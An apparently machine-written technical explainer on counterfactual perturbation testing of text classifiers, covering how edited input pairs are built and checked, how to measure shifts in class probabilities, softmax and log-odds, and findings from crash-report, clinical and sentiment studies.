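# Counterfactual perturbation testing of text classifiers: how predicted class probabilities move when the input is changed

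## What the test does and what it is not

Counterfactual perturbation testing is a way to examine text classifiers, which sort texts such as crash reports, patient notes or customer complaints into categories. A tester changes one fact in a text, runs the classifier on both versions and records how the predicted probabilities differ. Researchers use the method to look for demographic bias, to find out which facts a classifier's output depends on and, more ambitiously, to explore situations that are rare in the available records.

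A police report on a two-car collision might give the road, the weather and each driver's age, and state that neither driver was distracted. The classifier has to pick the driving error that caused the crash from a fixed list of possible answers, called its label set. *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of Michigan crash records, used seven labels, including speed and stopping violations, right-of-way violations and general unsafe driving. The classifier gives each label a probability, and a function called softmax makes the seven probabilities sum to one. These probabilities form the class distribution for that report.

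Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier gives 0.70 to speed and stopping violations, 0.05 to general unsafe driving and a total of 0.25 to the other five labels. The tester changes "not distracted" to "distracted" for one of the drivers and leaves every other word alone. The original and edited reports form a counterfactual pair. On the edited report, the classifier gives 0.62 to speed and stopping violations, 0.14 to general unsafe driving and 0.24 to the rest. Its first choice is the same, but the test measures how far the probabilities moved. General unsafe driving gained nine percentage points, nearly all of them from speed and stopping violations.

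The Michigan classifier was fine-tuned, which means that a language model already trained on a large body of general text was trained further on labelled examples. Here the examples were past crashes, each labelled with the error that a police officer recorded. A prompted model gets no such extra training; the user describes the task in words and the model answers. Because a fine-tuned classifier has learned patterns specific to one dataset, including how common each label is, results from a prompted model may not apply to it.

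### The procedure

The test has five steps.

1. *Choose the target factor.* This is the one thing the tester means to change: a driver's distraction, a patient's gender, a symptom. The tester should also write down at this point what the classifier ought to do in response.

2. *Edit the texts.* The edit changes the target factor and, ideally, nothing else. Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, raised a patient's heart rate from 89 to 120 beats per minute in an intensive-care note and kept the rest of the note as it was. They then ran a file-comparison program to catch any edit that had touched more than the intended variable.

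3. *Score both versions with the same classifier.* Nobody can rerun the crash with a distracted driver, but anybody can rerun the classifier. For a deterministic model, as Beckers points out in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, the output is simply a function of the input, so running the model on the changed text gives the counterfactual output. Models that draw their answers at random raise a harder question, on which researchers disagree, about what the answer "would have been". A classifier that reports its whole class distribution avoids it.

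4. *Measure the shift.* The simplest measure is whether the most probable label changed, but it misses a good deal. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) gives a case in which two language models scored a fixed list of diagnoses for a patient with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Removing the mention of that same disease in the patient's family cut the diagnosis's margin over its rivals by 9.50 in one model, Qwen, and by 6.13 in the other, BioMistral. Only BioMistral's top diagnosis changed. A count of changed labels would have recorded an effect in the model with the smaller shift and none in the other.

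5. *Compare the shift with a reference.* A classifier may respond to any change of wording, whatever the wording is about. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they merely paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Without the second figure the first looks like evidence of gender bias.

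Published tests often leave out the fifth step, but without a reference for comparison, a shift is hard to interpret even if the tester made the edit carefully.

### What ought to happen

Behavioural, or black-box, testing checks what a program does with its inputs without examining its internal workings. Metamorphic testing is a form of it that checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes in a known way. Software engineers developed these ideas before language models existed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied them to language models with CheckList, a testing method and a software tool that generates test cases in bulk. Two of CheckList's three test types use edited texts. One expects the prediction to stay the same after the edit, and the other expects it to change in a specified way.

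An invariance test checks whether a classifier's output stays the same after a change to the input that should not affect it. For example, swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline should not change the sentiment that a classifier detects. Google's commercial sentiment model failed on 20.8% of such swaps, where a failure meant that the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models fine-tuned on film reviews, failed on 7.6% and 6.4%.

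A directional test checks that the output moves in a stated direction, or at least does not move the wrong way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the prediction more positive. Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of the cases where Ribeiro and colleagues added a negative phrase like this. Neither type of test requires the tweet's true sentiment, since each only compares two predictions, so testers can run both on unlabelled texts.

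Medical studies use both expectations. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues tested eight prompted models, expecting a more abnormal vital sign to raise the predicted risk of death. On average across the models, the prediction moved in the expected direction for 67% of edits to full clinical notes, which is weak because random guessing would be right about half the time. It did so for 88% of edits when the researchers cut the notes down to a short template of the tested variables.

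*Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a much sharper response in a model fine-tuned to choose among 24 diseases. One description of a skin complaint mentioned silvery scales, a typical sign of psoriasis. Removing that clause cut the model's probability for psoriasis from more than 99.99% to 0.12%, and nearly all the probability moved to impetigo, a bacterial skin infection. Removing any other clause changed the psoriasis probability by less than 0.001 percentage points. The drop is in the expected direction, but Ahmed wrote this description for illustration and tried the procedure on only four texts, so the example cannot show how the model behaves in general.

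Testers have to judge from the subject matter how a prediction should respond to a change in the input, because the classifier's output cannot settle this. Skin findings should have little bearing on a diagnosis of inguinal hernia, but they can be real evidence for lupus, which is why *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* uses lupus as a control. Age should not matter in many decisions, but older patients tend to stay longer in intensive care. Yang and colleagues therefore claim only to show whether a model is sensitive to a factor, not whether it should be. The expectation is less definite for the distracted driver than in any of these cases. Distraction should make some kind of unsafe driving more probable, but it is much less clear which of the seven labels should gain probability, or how much.

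### Explanation, attack and attribution

The word "counterfactual" has many uses in AI research, as Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) remark in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. One of the most common is the counterfactual explanation, as when a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that it would have agreed to one $16,000 smaller. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) treats finding such an explanation for a text classifier as an optimisation problem. Given a text x and a classifier f, the task is to find the changed text x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ is a label different from the original. For "I liked the movie", a solution is "I hated the movie".

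In a perturbation test, the tester already has x′ and measures the classifier's output on it. An unchanged label is therefore a valid finding, and in an invariance test it is the desired one. In a counterfactual search, it is a failure. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, tried their search method on short film reviews with a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier and counted the 4.2% of cases where they could not change the label as failures of the method. A search can also alter whichever words change the label most easily, so it may never change the factor that the tester cares about.

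*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), which shares its main title with the CheckList paper, applies both procedures to six prompted models on 150 medical exam questions. In one half of the study, each model had to invent the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different, specified answer correct, and then answer the changed case. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In the other half, the researchers added an opening sentence giving the patient's race and sex, and 1,097 of 5,400 answers differed from the answer without it. The first figure depends on how well a model can devise and write a suitable edit, and on whether a small one exists for the specified answer, while the second comes from an edit that was the same for every model.

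An adversarial attack is also a search, but a human reader must still put the changed text in its original class, so that the classifier's new label is a mistake. This requirement makes attacks harder. One attack method, BAE, gets replacement words from a language model. In Pope and Fern's comparison, it failed to change RoBERTa's label for 69.4% of the short film reviews when it had to stay close to the original meaning, and for 16.6% when the restrictions were lifted. An attacker looks for the worst case and needs only one synonym or misspelling that works, while a perturbation test measures the response to a chosen edit, usually across many texts. A classifier can therefore do well on the test and still be easy to attack.

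Feature attribution scores each word or phrase in a text by its importance to the output. Saliency maps show how steeply the output changes with each part of the input. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one text. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a word's contribution across combinations with other words. These methods score what is already in the text, so they don't directly estimate what the classifier would predict if, for example, a fifty-year-old driver were changed to a sixteen-year-old.

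Attribution and testing are not always clearly distinct. Ahmed deleted each clause of a description in turn and recorded how much the probability dropped, which is attribution by perturbation. If Ahmed had deleted only the mention of silvery scales and predicted that the probability of psoriasis would fall, that would have been a directional test on a single pair.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

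The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to hold some labelled texts back from training and count how often its top label matches the recorded one. This accuracy measures how well the classifier does on crashes that happened. The perturbation test concerns the same crash with one fact changed, for which no officer recorded a label. Accuracy may also barely reflect how a classifier handles a rare factor. The Michigan records mark only about 4% of drivers as distracted, so a classifier could ignore distraction entirely and lose very little accuracy.

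Held-out texts usually come from the same source as the training texts and share their biases, so a classifier can score well by using shortcuts. In the CheckList study, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the held-out film reviews that contained a negation. On simple sentences that Ribeiro and colleagues built to isolate negation, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. These were freestanding sentences rather than edited pairs, but the results show the same weakness in held-out accuracy, since two models with similar scores handled negation very differently.

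A more accurate model can respond correctly to fewer edits than a less accurate one. About 7% of the intensive-care patients in the study by Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues died in hospital, so a program that always predicted survival would be right 93% of the time without responding to any edit. On the full notes, GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of their models at 88%, and its predicted probabilities moved in the expected direction for 64.6% of the edits. Phi4-14B was 28% accurate, but its probabilities moved in the expected direction for 73.1% of the edits. That does not make Phi4-14B the better model, because its average shift was close to zero, and a tiny shift in the right direction counts the same as a large one.

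Accuracy and stability can also go together, up to a point. Of the six models that Purkayastha and colleagues compared, MedGemma 27B was the most accurate, at 87.1%, and its answers changed least often when they added a demographic sentence. They still changed in 16.0% of comparisons. It is unclear how much of that is due to race and sex, for two reasons. The comparison was with the original question and not with a neutral rewording, and the added sentence sometimes contradicted the case. For example, it could describe a 45-year-old patient when the question was about a newborn.

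## How the changed texts are built and checked

A careless edit can make a result impossible to interpret. In the study by Purkayastha and colleagues, one of the contradictory cases began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". MedGemma changed its answer on that version, but the race, the sex, the age or the garbled opening could have caused the change.

### What a good edit must satisfy

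A good edit changes the target factor, leaves everything else unchanged, stays consistent with the rest of the text, and produces a text that reads like one the classifier could receive in use.

Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, wrote down similar conditions for product reviews, where one sentence may praise the battery and criticise the screen. An edit aimed at the screen must reverse the opinion of the screen and keep the opinion of the battery. For an original sentence x and an edited sentence x′, they also require:

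Sim(x, x′) ≥ τ_sem, EditDistance(x, x′) ≤ δ, Fluency(x′) ≥ τ_flu, Contradiction(x′) = 0

The two sentences must be close in meaning, the edit must be small, and the new sentence must be fluent and must not contradict itself. τ and δ are thresholds. Even a one-word edit can make a sentence contradict itself. For example, changing "nice and smooth" to "poor and smooth" in a sentence about a laptop's trackpad mixes praise with criticism.

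One of their conditions, that a sentiment classifier must give the target a new label before an edit is accepted, is unsuitable for perturbation testing. If the classifier under test also does this checking, the filter discards every pair whose label stayed the same, and the remaining pairs will show a strong response whatever the classifier is like. A person or a different model has to judge whether the target factor changed.

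The four conditions can also conflict. For example, a tester might want to know whether a patient's sex affects the probabilities from a classifier that chooses among several diagnoses, including pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). An invented note for this test is "A 34-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, has sudden shortness of breath and a swollen left calf."

Changing "woman" to "man" in a note about a pregnant woman alters only the target factor, but the note now describes a pregnant man. Some transgender men do become pregnant, but the classifier has probably seen very few notes like this one and may respond to the unusual combination instead of the sex. Deleting the pregnancy as well would avoid this problem. However, pregnancy raises the risk of blood clots, so a drop in the predicted probability of pulmonary embolism could then be a correct response to the missing pregnancy.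 The tester could leave such notes out, but the findings would then apply only to notes without sex-specific content.

When a note describes a pregnant patient, it is usually better to delete the mention of pregnancy before writing the female and male versions. Both texts are then consistent and differ only in the patient's sex. However, neither describes the patient in the original note, so the pair cannot show how the classifier treats pregnant women.

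Such clashes are common when facts are correlated. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied an existing method that changes one concept at a time. It produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and an executive who earned less than $3,000 a month. Such an executive could exist, but the data contain nobody like that. They instead paired each record with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, so both texts describe people of a kind found in the data. But if two features differ, the tester cannot tell which of them changed the prediction.

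### Edits that follow a rule

Generating texts from records gives the tester the most control. Mayne and colleagues started from tables with one person per row and used a template to turn each row into a short description, such as one of a man "between 25 and 54 years old, employed in the private sector". The tester changes one field and runs the template again, so no other word can change. The typical failure is an unlikely combination of field values, as with the executive. Template text is also much plainer than a police report or a clinical note, and a classifier may handle the two differently.

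When the text already exists, the simplest edit is to swap words, for instance "he" for "she". De-Arteaga and colleagues did this in 2019 with online biographies to see whether gender affected a classifier's prediction of the person's occupation. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, consider such pairs flawed because the swap leaves other things that correlate with gender unchanged. The swap is still suitable for testing whether the classifier responds to gender words, but it won't show how the classifier would treat a typical biography of a woman with the same job.

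Swaps can also be incomplete. *iFlip* (2026), which compared several automatic ways of writing counterfactuals, reports that the older methods often changed only some of the mentions of a person or thing. Simple word lists also have trouble with English pronouns, because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his".

Deleting a clause, as Ahmed did with the silvery scales, needs no new wording, but it removes a fact without stating the opposite. If a tester deletes "not distracted" from a crash report, the driver's attention becomes unknown. Lemberger and Saillenfest measured this difference with CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that people had edited, and a classifier that predicted one to five stars. The predicted rating rose by an average of 1.83 stars when the edit turned a bad opinion of the food into a good one, but by only 0.93 when the edited review gave no clear opinion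 of the food.

### Edits that rewrite the text

Some factors, such as tone, are not confined to one word or clause. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment on earnings calls, in which company managers discuss their results with financial analysts. A language model, Llama 3 70B, rewrote the transcripts in a different tone, with the aim of keeping the economic message. The main danger of editing style is changing the content too, for example by adding an invented figure. A second copy of the same model therefore scored both versions for qualities such as confidence and sentiment, and flagged false statements. Checking this way takes little work, although two copies of one model may well overlook the same mistakes.

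People can make changes that no simple rule covers. For CEBaB, editors took 2,299 reviews and changed the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise, and several annotators then rated each result. Human-edited pairs became common in 2020, when Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers revise texts just enough to change the correct label. They added the revised texts to the training data and called this counterfactually augmented data. In the same year, Gardner and colleagues had experts make small changes to test examples, usually so that the correct label changed, and called each group of related examples a contrast set. Rafiuddin and colleagues note that later studies did not always find that counterfactually augmented data made classifiers more robust.

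Human editing is expensive, especially in fields such as medicine where the editors need training. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, automated the work with T5, a language model that they trained to fill gaps in a text. Their program removed the words that most influenced a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, gave T5 the label the new text should have, and tried different amounts of removal until the classifier's label changed. It changed the label for all 5,000 film reviews tested, with word changes averaging 17.3% of the original length. Ross and colleagues found these edits similar to human ones in size and fluency. Because the program used the classifier to choose its edits, however, it could not have served as a neutral source of test pairs for that classifier.

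Today testers more often describe the change to a prompted model and let it rewrite the text.

### How often model-written edits fail

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Purkayastha and colleagues had models change a medical case so that a different answer became correct. The target was the first answer option that differed from the model's own answer. An attempt succeeded if the model's answer to the changed case moved to that target and the change was plausible and limited in scope. Of 900 attempts, 228 succeeded.

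In one successful edit, MedGemma changed a man's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg in a question about the loading dose of heparin, a blood thinner. This doubled the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units, the target option. In a failed edit, GPT-4o mini had to change a case of bowel inflammation so that a different biopsy finding would fit, but it changed the patient from a man to a woman. The edit was plausible and tiny, but it had no bearing on the biopsy, so the answer stayed the same.

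Most of the 672 failures were of this kind:

| Type of failure | Attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The answer did not change | 385 | 57.3% |
| The edit changed too many details | 175 | 26.0% |
| The model asserted the target answer without changing the clinical facts | 104 | 15.5% |
| A program could not read the output | 8 | 1.2% |

When the answer did not change, the edit may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the model may have failed to respond to it. The study cannot separate the two because the same model wrote the edit and answered the question, so these figures do not show that three quarters of model-written edits are bad. The average success rate of 25.3% also covers wide variation between models. MedGemma succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts and a DeepSeek model in 10.0%.

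The plausibility judgements are another weak point. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models under test, made 837 of the 900, and MedGemma made the other 63. No clinician checked them. No attempt fell into the category for implausible changes, which may mean that the models write realistic cases or that the judges were lenient.

*UNMASK* (2026) tested model-written edits meant to remove a superficial feature from a text without changing its correct label. A language model screened the edits, and a human reviewer then examined 100 that had passed. The feature was gone in 98 of them and the correct label was intact in 94. The label survived in 49 of the 50 edits to online comments and in 45 of the 50 edits to sentence pairs, which a classifier must sort by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. So model-written edits can be good when the instruction names the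 feature and a filter removes the bad ones. However, the 94% comes from a single reviewer and leaves out the edits that the filter rejected.

Models can usually find an edit that changes their own prediction, but they often fail to find the smallest one. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models simple tasks, such as guessing from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations of age and education, so the researchers could run a model on all of them and find the smallest change that altered its prediction. On average, the models succeeded 97.14% of the time when asked for any change that would alter their prediction, but only 36.30% of the time when asked for the smallest.

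The successful changes were often extreme. When asked to alter a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When told to make the smallest change, models mostly made changes too small to switch the prediction. Random variation doesn't explain this, because for one Llama model, 91.4% of the failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt.

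Success rates also depend on the task. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar tested seven models on six datasets in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025). On film reviews, six of the seven reached the intended label more than 80% of the time, but on school mathematics problems most succeeded less than 10% of the time. In one problem, a model had to change the numbers so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

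They also found that results depended on whether the earlier conversation was still in the model's context when it answered the changed text. Keeping the conversation in context raised the success rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the mathematics problems from 13% to 61%, but lowered that of a DeepSeek model on film reviews from 92% to 54%. A tester who uses a prompted model should therefore score each text in a new conversation. A fine-tuned classifier that reads one text at a time does not have this problem.

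Two studies differ on whether larger models do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the predicted label changes, rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. Their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, so the gain from size may come mainly among smaller models, but their stricter task could also explain the difference. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

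Kalyvas and colleagues also prompted each model to list the words behind its prediction before editing them. The edits were then smaller and more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they changed the model's prediction less reliably. An edit can look right to a human reader without changing what the model depends on. This is a good reason for the tester to decide in advance which fact to change and to use the language model only to write the new wording.

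### Editing the representation instead of the text

A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called its representation, before a final layer computes the class probabilities. Lemberger and Saillenfest change this representation instead of the text. They developed the method partly for cases where a changed text would make no sense.

The method uses a BERT model with fixed weights and a set of texts labelled for the target factor, such as gender. It finds the directions in the model's representations that vary with gender. It then splits each text's representation x into x∥, which lies along those directions, and x⊥, the remainder, from which no linear predictor can recover gender. For a factor with k possible values, x∥ has at most k − 1 dimensions, so with two gender labels, changing the gender affects only one dimension out of hundreds.

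The method keeps x⊥ and replaces x∥ with the value that would be typical for the new gender z:

x∥(new) = W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

The matrix W(z) and the vector b(z) come from a linear regression on the texts that really have gender z. The new x∥ therefore depends on the rest of the text, so two different texts about men do not receive the same "female" component. Lemberger and Saillenfest call the result a counterfactual representation, and the classifier can score it like any other representation.

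To test whether these counterfactual representations are good substitutes for edited texts, the researchers built a dataset of 40,000 template sentences about people's moods. A program could change the gender or race in any sentence, producing a real edited text for comparison. A simple classifier trained on BERT's representations then predicted one of five moods, once from the edited sentence and once from the counterfactual representation.

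For gender, the two versions had the same most probable mood in 82.7% of cases. The average total variation distance between their class distributions was 0.158. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The researchers then trained a classifier on data in which 80% of the joyful sentences but only 20% of the others were about women. Agreement fell to 71.8% and the distance rose to 0.237. The substitute was less accurate for this biased classifier, the kind that testers most want to examine.

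The two methods also differed in the average size of the shift from the original text. For the classifier trained on balanced data, genuine edits moved the class distribution by 0.159 and counterfactual representations moved it by 0.013. A likely reason is that changing names and pronouns alters BERT's representation in many ways besides the gender directions, while the counterfactual representations differ from the original only in those directions. If so, most of the 0.159 was a response to wording. For the biased classifier, counterfactual representations overstated the shift, giving 0.280 where genuine edits gave 0.225.

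On the human-edited restaurant reviews, the direct method got the sign of every average change in rating right, but not always the approximate size. For example, changing bad service to good raised the predicted rating by 1.36 stars with human edits and by 2.02 with counterfactual representations. For single reviews, the method was poor at predicting which star ratings would gain or lose probability. It scored about 0.87 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and a random guess scores 1.00. Finding another review with the same opinions did slightly better, at 0.83.

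Editing the text is therefore the better way to find out which labels gain or lose probability, wherever a plausible edited text exists. Editing the model's representation is more useful when no such text exists, as with the pregnant patient, or when editing thousands of texts would cost too much. But it requires access to the model's internals, and nobody can read an edited representation to check that it makes sense.

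### Checks on the finished pairs

The easiest way to check an edited text is to compare it automatically with the original, as Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues did with their clinical notes. The comparison shows every word that changed, including those that a language model changed without being told to. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses a stricter rule for edits that should replace a single value. A language model accepts an edit only if one value differs and the surrounding wording is intact, and the new value must be of similar length. Changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends" fails because it adds a fact.

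A comparison program cannot detect whether the new text contradicts itself or whether the correct label has changed. People should check for this by reading a sample of the pairs that includes every kind of edit, preferably without seeing the classifier's output. The audit in *UNMASK* covered five edits for each tested feature. Language models can screen the rest. In the user study in *iFlip*, human and model ratings agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The model ratings were more extreme, so a cut-off chosen for human ratings may not work for them.

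Fluency can also be measured automatically. Ross and colleagues hid each word of a text in turn, measured how badly a language model predicted it, and divided the result for the edited text by the result for the original. A ratio near 1 means that the model predicted the words of both texts about equally well, and their edited film reviews scored 0.981. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) used perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives each next word a lower probability.

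A fluent rewrite can still be a poor edit if it changes too much of the original. In one of the comparisons by Wang and colleagues, news articles rewritten by a Qwen model had an average perplexity of 53, against 96 for the originals, so they looked more fluent. But the model made 1.14 word changes for every word in the original, which means it had in effect written new articles. A shift in the classifier's output after such a rewrite shows very little about any one factor.

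The tester should report how much text changed. The usual measure is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original into the changed text, divided by the number of words in the original. Removing "not" from "not distracted" in a 200-word crash report gives 1/200, or 0.005. An average can hide a few complete rewrites, so the tester should also report the largest values. Deliberately varying the amount of change also helps. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) describes test texts in which a language model rewrote one, two or three sentences, so that readers can see how the result depends on how much was changed.

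The same work checks every model-written edit and discards those that fail to produce the intended change. Testers who do this should state how many pairs they discarded and why. If the filter mostly removes long or complicated texts, the results will mainly describe the classifier's behaviour on short, simple ones.

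## From raw scores to a class distribution

Before a classifier produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. Converting logits to probabilities magnifies some changes and shrinks others, so two edits that change the logits by the same amount can move the probability by sixty percentage points in one text and by a hundredth of a point in another.

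### Softmax

For K labels with logits z₁ to z_K, softmax gives label k the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. For example, three labels with logits 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Adding 100 to all three logits would change nothing, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. For any two labels a and b,

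log(p_a / p_b) = z_a − z_b

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a against b. If an edit raises the third logit from 0 to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probabilities become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The first label's probability falls by nine percentage points, although its logit is unchanged and its log-odds against the second label are still 1. A fall in a label's probability therefore doesn't show that the edit lowered that label's score, because another label's score may have risen.

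### Three ways to obtain the logits

In the oldest method, developers add a small final layer with one output per label to a model such as BERT and train this classification layer on labelled examples. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that such a model can only divide its probability among the available labels. Ahmed's symptom classifier has a more complex scoring head, but it also applies softmax to one logit per disease.

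Generative language models have no classification layer. They predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 entries. A developer can add one new token per label to this vocabulary, fine-tune the model to produce the right one after each text, and apply softmax to the logits of those tokens only. Chen and colleagues did this with seven label tokens for their crash classifier, and computed the training loss over the same seven. Because the new tokens have no other use, the result works much like a classification layer.

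With a prompted model, the tester usually has to use ordinary answer words or letters to represent the classes. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The tester takes the probabilities of, say, "yes" and "no" and divides each by their sum.

To score a label of several tokens, *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, and then normalises over the label set. Every extra token multiplies the label's probability by a number no greater than one, so longer labels tend to score lower. *JET* (2026) scores answers in the same way and warns that the result depends on the answers' wording and length and on the set of candidates. Listing the same candidate twice, for example, changes the distribution.

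Some commercial services return only the 20 most probable tokens. If an answer option is missing from those 20, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) estimates its probability from the probability that the returned tokens don't account for. If no option appears, it gives every option the same probability. These methods are reasonable for a survey simulation but risky in a perturbation test. An option might rank nineteenth for the original text and twenty-first for the edited one, and part of the measured shift would then come from the estimate.

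### What rescaling hides

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 and "no" a probability of 0.01. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.67 and 0.33, which looks like a moderately confident answer. The rescaled figures don't show that the model put 97% of the probability on other tokens.

Rescaling can hide a shift or exaggerate it. If an edit raises the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from 0.02 and 0.01 to 0.40 and 0.20, the model has become far more likely to answer the question, but the rescaled distribution is unchanged. If an edit instead swaps the original two, so that "yes" has 0.01 and "no" has 0.02, only one percentage point has moved in the full vocabulary, but the rescaled distribution shows a shift of 33 points and a changed answer. A tester who rescales should therefore report the sum of the unrescaled answer probabilities for both texts.

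The rescaling can also be done incorrectly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) divides by the sum, as above, and criticises earlier work for applying softmax to the probabilities instead of the logits. For probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, softmax gives 0.502 and 0.498, so small probabilities come out nearly equal whatever their ratio.

The first token may also not match the answer the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. For example, the token "A" may be the start of "A possible answer could be C" (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025, *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*).

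They also measured how often the most probable first token was an answer letter. For Llama-3.1-8B, this happened on 9.5% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and 2.4% of questions from SciQ, a set of science questions. Yet when they compared only the letters, the most probable one was correct for 97.1% of the SciQ questions. So the ranking of the options can be accurate even when another token is more probable than any answer letter.

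A simple remedy is to start the model's reply for it, with words such as "my answer is:". This raised the share of valid first tokens to 99.3% on MMLU and 100% on SciQ. The effect varies by model, and Phi-4-14B still put a valid letter first in only 41.2% of MMLU questions.

A perturbation test measures how much probability moves, so it needs more than a correct ranking, and here the evidence is less favourable. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) simulated 32 million survey answers with ten open models and varied how the prompt presented the options, for example by reversing their order or replacing the full text with letters. Agreement between the versions was measured with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Among models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and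 0.74 when the same models had to write one of the permitted options.

The answer labels can matter as much as the text. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 open models rate symptoms from interviews using the letters A to D. Reversing the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people who screened positive by a median of 21 percentage points and by as much as 85. Even if a tester uses the same labels for both texts in a pair, the size of the shift may depend on how the letters are assigned.

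Probability scores and written answers can disagree even when the tester scores whole sentences instead of first tokens. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models used a person's correct pronouns, both by comparing the probabilities of otherwise identical sentences and by letting the models write. The two methods conflicted in 20.2% of cases. If users will see written answers, the tester should score those too, at least for a sample of the pairs. The problem does not arise for a fine-tuned classifier with its own output layer or label tokens, because its output is the class distribution.

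### Saturation and log-odds

With two labels, the probability of the first depends only on the logit difference d:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose that an edit lowers d from 12 to 9. The probability falls from 0.999994 to 0.99988, or about 0.012 percentage points. In another text, the edit lowers d from 1 to −2. The probability falls from 0.73 to 0.12, and the predicted label changes. In both texts the log-odds fall by 3, which divides the odds by about 20. The probability barely moves in the first text because it is saturated, meaning it is so close to 1 that even a large change in the logits has little effect on it.

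Fine-tuning encourages saturation. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so training can keep pushing the logits apart after the classifier already predicts the right label. In Ahmed's training run, the classifier became more confident on its training examples between the fourth and fifth passes through the data, as the loss fell from 0.027 to 0.008, but its accuracy on the test texts stayed at 95.42%.

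Saturation can even reverse the order of two effects. When Ahmed removed "severe shaking chills" from a description of malaria, the probability of malaria fell from 99.98% to 99.96%. Removing a stiff neck from a description of arthritis lowered the probability of arthritis from 98.69% to 98.02%, a drop more than thirty times as large. But the log-odds of the disease against all the others combined, log(p / (1 − p)), fell by about 0.7 for malaria and only 0.4 for arthritis. Removing the chills roughly doubled the small probability left for other diseases. Ahmed describes both predictions as stable, which is fair if only the diagnosis matters, but shaking chills do affect the classifier's output.

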